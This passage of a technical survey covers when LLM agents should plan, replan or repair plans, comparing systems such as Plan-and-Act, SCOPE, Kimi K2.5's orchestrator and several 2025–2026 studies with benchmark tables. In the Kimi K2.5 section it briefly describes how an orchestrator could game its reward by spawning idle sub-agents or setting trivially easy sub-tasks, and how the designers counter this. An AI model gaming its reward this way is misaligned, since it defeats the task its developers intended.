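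In other systems, the manager learns but the workers stay fixed. The main example is *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a model that Moonshot AI trained with reinforcement learning to direct copies of earlier models.

In *Plan-and-Act*, Erdogan, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained both levels of a web agent, the planner and the executor, by imitation. One model judged which recorded runs had succeeded, and another wrote plans that could have led to the successful ones. The planner learned to write similar plans, and the executor learned to carry them out.

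*SCOPE* (2025) is closer to Dayan and Hinton's scheme, because both its "manager" and its "employee" learn by reinforcement learning. The manager practises in a learned model of the environment, which is used to check whether the trained employee can reach each proposed sub-goal within a set number of steps. The manager therefore learns what its actual employee can do, whereas HAC trains managers as if their workers were perfect. Because the employee has already finished training, the manager's experience does not go out of date.

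| System | Who learns from the task's reward | What the worker is rewarded for | What returns to the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted planner and actor | Nobody | Nothing | A report of success or difficulty, and the current state |
| *Plan-and-Act* | Nobody directly, since both levels imitate successful runs | Nothing | The new web page and the earlier plans and actions |
| *Kimi K2.5* | The manager | Nothing, since the workers are frozen | The workers' results |
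| *SCOPE* | The manager | Reaching the sub-goal | The state after the attempt |

An earlier system, ArCHer (2024), also had two levels. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), the upper level estimated the value of each complete reply rather than setting sub-goals, and the lower level used this value as its reward for choosing the words.

A single model can also act as both manager and worker. In *HiPER* (2026), the model first decides whether to keep its current sub-goal. If so, the system copies the sub-goal unchanged. Otherwise, the model writes a new one. The model then chooses an action. Training gives separate credit to the decision to switch, the choice of sub-goal and the action.

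*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (2026) bases the credit for replanning on the difference between the estimated returns from replanning and from continuing, the same comparison as in the interruption theorem. At the locked door, the estimated return is −45 for replanning and −60 for continuing, a gain of 15. If the model replans with probability 0.2, its average return is −57, so replanning is 12 points better than average and continuing is 3 points worse. Training then makes replanning more likely. Option-critic collapsed when it learned when to end options from a similar comparison, so a method like this depends heavily on how well it estimates the two returns.

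### Planning never, every few steps or always

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes replanning at every step as "expensive but robust". It is certainly expensive, but the experiments give less support to the claim that it is robust.

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, varied how often a language model writes a plan. The same model plans and acts, so there is no separate worker. At each step it outputs an action, sometimes preceded by a new plan, which replaces the old one in the model's input. The plan guides the model's actions for several steps, as a sub-goal would.

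The main task was Crafter, a two-dimensional game based on Minecraft, with 22 achievements. The table shows the share of the maximum reward and the average number of tokens the model wrote.

| Model | When it plans | Reward | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, no extra training | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Llama 70B, no extra training | Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Llama 70B, no extra training | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
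| Llama 8B, reinforcement learning only | Never | 0.274 | 505 |
| Llama 8B, reinforcement learning only | When it chooses | 0.210 | 10,819 |
| Llama 8B, imitation then reinforcement learning | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
| Llama 8B, imitation then reinforcement learning | When it chooses | 0.387 | 1,714 |

The larger model did best when it planned every four steps. Planning at every step used more than three times as many tokens and was barely better than not planning. But the differences in reward are small. The gap between 0.349 and 0.379 is about two-thirds of an achievement.

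"Never" here means that the agent had no plan, so this is not a test of a fixed plan. Another task, POGS, comes closer to being one. The agent has to find its way through a network but can see only the connections near its current position. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with no plan, or with a plan every 16 steps, than with more frequent plans. Most runs with the 16-step interval ended before the model made a second plan, so rarely revising the plan worked better than revising it often. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that the task was easy enough for this model to solve without planning.

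When they told models to plan only when necessary, the models tended to plan always or never. They therefore trained a smaller model, first to imitate 1,024 runs in which the larger one had planned every 2 to 12 steps, and then by reinforcement learning on the game's reward. Letting the model plan made it worse if it had skipped the imitation stage. After both stages, it slightly outperformed the best version of the larger model while writing 85% fewer tokens.

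This shows that plans helped the trained model, but not that its choice of when to plan did, because none of the trained versions planned at fixed intervals. Some indirect evidence about timing comes from a separate language model, which judged that after reinforcement learning the agent completed 20% of its plans within 15 steps (up from 16%) and had a good reason, such as the arrival of a monster, to replace another 41% (up from 35%). The agent neither finished the remaining 39% in that time nor had a clear reason to drop them.

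Paglieri and colleagues also tried penalizing the agent for each token of a plan, which works like the deliberation cost. The agent planned less often and wrote shorter plans, with little effect on its score. In a separate test, they weakened the training term that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. The agent then planned only once, at the start, which is the opposite of option-critic's collapse.

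The trained agent also followed plans that people wrote for it, and with these plans it mined a diamond, which it never did on its own. It kept responding to plans even though all its reward came from the task, whereas Jameson's low level ignored its target when rewarded only for the task.

### A web agent that replans after every action

*Plan-and-Act* has a separate planner and executor. Suppose a user asks the agent to follow the top contributor to a project on GitHub. The first plan can only include a step such as "identify the top contributor", because the planner does not yet have the name. Once the executor has opened the list of contributors, the planner can put the name in the next plan.

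Erdogan and colleagues tested the agent on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on websites such as a shop, a forum and a map. They built both levels from Llama 70B and compared a plan fixed at the start with a new plan after every action:

| Executor | Fixed plan | New plan after every action |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 29.6% | 44.2% |
| Trained on the benchmark's own examples | 42.4% | 48.5% |
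| Trained on these and 923 further runs | 43.6% | 53.9% |

With the best executor, replanning raised the number of completed tasks from 72 to 89. However, the planner that could replan was also trained on extra examples of revised plans, so some of the gain may come from that extra training.

The new plans also serve as a memory. The executor discards old web pages, but each plan can record what the agent has found, such as the contributor's name. An executor that kept notes might therefore do better even with a fixed plan. An experiment could separate the effect of memory from the effect of revision by having the same trained planner record each discovery without changing the remaining steps.

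Adding an untrained planner reduced the share of tasks that the best executor completed from 37.0% to 23.6%. Fine-tuning the planner on only the benchmark's 1,113 examples lowered the share further, to 20.6%, because the planner did not generalise to new tasks. Giving such a planner more chances to intervene would not necessarily help.

In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), planners could revise their plans once after exploring the websites. The agents then completed more sub-goals and more tasks, even though their plans looked less like human-written ones. For plans in ordinary language, the share of perfect matches fell from 60.6% to 56.1%. A planner that knows which pages and buttons exist can write a plan that is less elegant but easier to carry out.

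### Replanning only when a step fails

In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) compared planning at every step with replanning only when needed. Their agents answered questions by calling search tools. For example, to find out whether Google has more employees than Instagram's parent company, an agent has to identify the parent company, look up both employee counts and compare them.

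One version chose one call at a time. The other wrote a complete list of calls, ran it, and planned again only if a call failed. Both had the same tools, examples and call limits. The table shows some of the results, averaged over three runs.

| Question set | Model | Accuracy, replanning on failure | Accuracy, planning every step | Input tokens, on failure | Input tokens, every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
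| KQA Pro | GPT-5-mini | 90.1% | 91.2% | 21,144 | 97,239 |
| GrailQA | Gemini 3 Flash | 84.5% | 69.1% | 14,493 | 51,923 |
| WebQSP | Qwen3 235B | 78.0% | 78.4% | 6,098 | 18,809 |
| GraphQ | GPT-4.1-mini | 53.5% | 54.0% | 20,535 | 32,665 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3 235B | 51.7% | 61.5% | 23,911 | 33,917 |

Replanning on failure was more accurate than planning every step in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, and less accurate in the other nine. Most differences were small. Planning every step always took more input tokens, by a factor of 1.3 to 4.7, because the model had to process the instructions and tool descriptions again each time.

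The saving in money may be smaller than the saving in input tokens. Otani and colleagues write that complete plans also reduce output tokens for both reasoning models, but their figures show this only for GPT-5-mini. The other three models produced more output with complete plans. For GPT-4.1-mini on HotpotQA, replanning on failure saved 31% of the input tokens. If an output token costs four times as much as an input token, the total saving in money is about 19%.

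They also made the tools less forgiving, so that more calls failed. Both versions usually lost about the same amount of accuracy. Choosing each call after seeing the last result therefore gave no consistent advantage, even when calls failed more often.

These tasks suit an event trigger because a tool that finds nothing reports a failure, and the databases do not change while the agent is working. But if a call returns a plausible but wrong answer, nothing triggers a new plan. The experiment also did not test an agent that could never revise its plan, so it shows that an agent can wait for a failure before revising, but not that it can do without revision.

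*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) isolates the timing of revision more directly. In it, an agent works alongside a partner and forms beliefs about what the partner is doing. The versions in the table used the same planner, observations and instructions for forming beliefs, and differed only in what triggered a new plan. The results are for one setting.

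| Trigger for a new plan | Reward | Replans per episode |
|---|---|---|
| The partner's behaviour contradicts the agent's beliefs | 1,533 | 2 |
| Ten steps have passed | 1,490 | 43 |
| The partner finishes a skill or picks up a relevant item | 1,510 | 169 |
| Another language model recommends it | 1,480 | 119 |

All four earned similar rewards, so most of the extra plans were unnecessary. The pattern was broadly similar in other settings. But the comparison does not show that the timing of the two plans mattered. Forty-three replans at ten-step intervals imply an episode of about 430 steps, so a fixed schedule with two replans would need an interval of roughly 200 steps. If that schedule also earned about 1,500, planning rarely would be enough.

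### Why frequent planning sometimes hurts

Paglieri and colleagues list three drawbacks of writing a new plan: the tokens it uses, the delay, and the instability from changing direction. They measured the tokens directly. The games they used did not advance until the agent moved, so delay could not explain the lower scores.

To look for instability, the researchers counted how often the agent in POGS returned to where it had been two steps earlier. Agents that planned at every step did this most and succeeded less often than those that planned at moderate intervals. This fits the idea that the agents kept changing their plans, but it is only a correlation. Agents that never planned also turned back often, so turning back can also result from having no plan.

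The lower scores could also come from too much reasoning, or from a longer input that distracts the model from important details. The paper doesn't test either explanation separately. One test would be to have the model write a plan at every step but discard three out of every four, so that it does the same amount of planning but changes direction less often. Formatting can also cause some of the harm. On Crafter, Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes confused the marker for a plan with the markers it had learned to use for its private reasoning.

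The agent may also repeat work. When Otani and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash choose one call at a time, it repeated an identical call on 45.5% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.9% when it wrote complete plans. They suggest that writing out all the remaining steps encourages the model to find another approach. But repetition does not always reduce accuracy by much. GPT-5-mini repeated calls on 39.5% of the questions when it planned every step, with 59.3% accuracy, and on 6.3% when it did not, with 60.5% accuracy.

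Another explanation is that the agent never compared the new plan with the old one, a comparison the interruption theorem requires. In Paglieri and colleagues' fixed schedules, each new plan replaced the old one. If the two plans are about equally good but lead in different directions, each replacement can waste the steps the agent has already taken. A rule that kept the old plan unless the new one was better by some margin, as EAT does for sub-goals, might let an agent reconsider often without constantly turning back.

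*When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) proposes penalizing an agent for how much it changes its plan. A repair changes only the broken part, while replanning may change everything. Suppose a new plan would be worth 5 points more than a repair, but the agent would lose 2 more points producing it and would change six steps instead of one. The new plan gains 3 points overall but changes five more steps, so the agent should choose the repair if the penalty is at least 0.6 points per changed step. The penalty might be that high if, for example, other agents have already started work that depends on those steps.

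As models become cheaper, so does writing a plan. The paper concludes that once replanning is free, only a penalty for changing the plan would stop an agent from replanning after nearly every disturbance. That holds only if the agent can judge plans correctly, since noisy estimates are another reason to switch only when a new plan looks better by some margin.

Repairing part of a plan can also save tokens. *Repair the Core, Not the Symptom* (Song and Cai, 2026) presents a method that looks for the early decision that caused later errors and corrects the part of the plan around it. On synthetic plans and a benchmark for tracing failures, it recovered as well as a method that reconsidered the entire history, and used up to 7.4 times fewer tokens per successful repair. This supports the idea behind EMERGE-Policy's recovery sub-goals, although the tests used records of failed runs rather than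 a robot in a changing scene.

### When the worker does not report a problem

A planner that waits for the worker to report failure depends on the worker to notice it. Li and colleagues tested whether workers do so in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. They gave workers sub-goals that were impossible in the current state and recorded how often the workers returned control to the planner in their first response.

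GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, reported blocked sub-goals only 0.4% of the time. When it also received the relevant facts about the state, the figure rose to 94.5%. Random facts in the same format and irrelevant text of the same length made no difference. The actor could report a blocked sub-goal, but usually didn't recognise that it was blocked. The delivery robot has the same problem when it can't tell a locked door from an unlocked one, and letting the planner respond faster would not solve it.

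Planners and actors often disagreed about the state even when both were the same model. Two copies of GPT-5.6-sol disagreed at 41.6% of handovers when given screenshots, but at only 2.5% when given a text description, so most of this model's disagreements over screenshots came from reading the image.

Li and colleagues found at least one disagreement in 85% of the failed runs they analysed. That figure alone does not show that disagreement caused the failures, because a long run has many handovers and disagreements were common even when the actor followed every sub-goal. Their interventions are stronger evidence. In one test, giving a pair of GPT-5.6 models correct facts from the game raised success from 47.2% to 84.1%.

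An agent on a real website has no such source of facts. Li and colleagues therefore also had the planner and actor describe the state separately, and paused the task whenever the descriptions conflicted. The models then discussed the conflict and could revise the sub-goal or the next action. For the same pair of models, this raised success on MiniGrid from 38.6% to 54.4%. On 361 ordinary desktop tasks, it improved success by no more than one percentage point over the better of two existing methods. If both models make the same mistake, their descriptions can agree, and then no discussion starts.

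### An orchestrator that learns to direct sub-agents

Kimi K2.5's manager, called an orchestrator, can work on a task itself or create sub-agents and give each one part of it. For example, it might send ten sub-agents to research ten different companies. According to Kimi's own announcement, it can use up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 steps in total, and the sub-agents' roles are not fixed in advance.

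Training all these agents together would make it hard to assign credit, because some sub-agents may make mistakes even when the final answer is right, and most may do their jobs well even when it is wrong. Moonshot AI therefore freezes the sub-agents and treats their results as observations, like web search results, so that only the orchestrator's decisions receive credit. Freezing them meets the condition in the 1999 theory that the manager must choose among behaviours that do not change. However, it also prevents the sub-agents from getting better at the tasks the orchestrator gives them.

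The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ × r(parallel) + λ₂ × r(finish) + r(performance)

The last term measures the quality of the final result. The first term rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents, because otherwise it may learn to do everything itself. *Kimi K2.5* calls this "serial collapse". As with the collapse of learned options, the system is designed with a hierarchy but doesn't use it.

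An orchestrator rewarded for creating sub-agents can collect the reward by creating many with no useful work to do. The middle term therefore rewards it for the share of sub-tasks that the sub-agents finish. In a feudal system, the worker would receive this reward, but here the manager does. The orchestrator could still increase it by setting very easy sub-tasks, as HAC's managers seem to have done when every miss carried a penalty. Moonshot AI gradually reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so by the end of training the reward depends only on the result.

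The training also limits "critical steps", which count the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent in each parallel group. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to create three sub-agents, which need 12, 20 and 15 steps. This counts as 1 + 20 = 21 critical steps. If it created them one after another, using one step for each, the total would be 13 + 21 + 16 = 50. Splitting off another small task would not reduce the count of 21, but dividing the 20-step task might.

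On tasks that required searching many sources, the swarm was up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. It also raised F1 from 72.8% to 79.0%. F1 combines the share of correct items that an agent finds with the share of its answers that are correct. These gains reflect the combined effects of working in parallel, using more agents and choosing new sub-tasks as results come in, so they do not measure how much revision alone helped.

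In the scheme for counting critical steps, the orchestrator acts again only after the slowest sub-agent in a group has finished. This is call-and-return execution for a whole group. The orchestrator can't change direction until then, so if one sub-agent's result after three steps makes the other searches pointless, they may still run for another 17 steps. Letting the orchestrator cancel sub-agents early would save steps in such cases, but it would have to read partial results and decide which ones to trust.

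### Teams of agents in current use

Other developers also let a lead agent divide up work during a task. *SwarmBench* (2026) distinguishes these systems, called swarms, from fixed workflows by whether the set of sub-agents can change during the task. In *Claude Code Swarms*, Osmani (2026) describes how a lead agent in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can assign research, coding and debugging to teammate agents that work in parallel.

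It is less clear how many lead agents have learned this by reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found only one company, Moonshot AI, that had publicly described such training. The paper treats Claude Code as evidence that a tool supports delegation, not that anyone trained the lead agent to delegate. The next version of Moonshot AI's model, Kimi K2.6, can use up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps, but these figures describe scale and don't show when an agent should revise its plan.

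*SwarmResearch* (2026) tested an orchestrator that directs coding agents on 15 open-ended optimisation problems. With the same budget of $50 per problem, its system did better than CORAL, another multi-agent system, on ten problems and equally well on two. This is a fair comparison of two complete systems, but they differ in more than how often the orchestrator changes its instructions. To measure the value of revision, a developer could compare the orchestrator's normal behaviour with a version that assigns all the work before any results arrive, using the same number of tokens.
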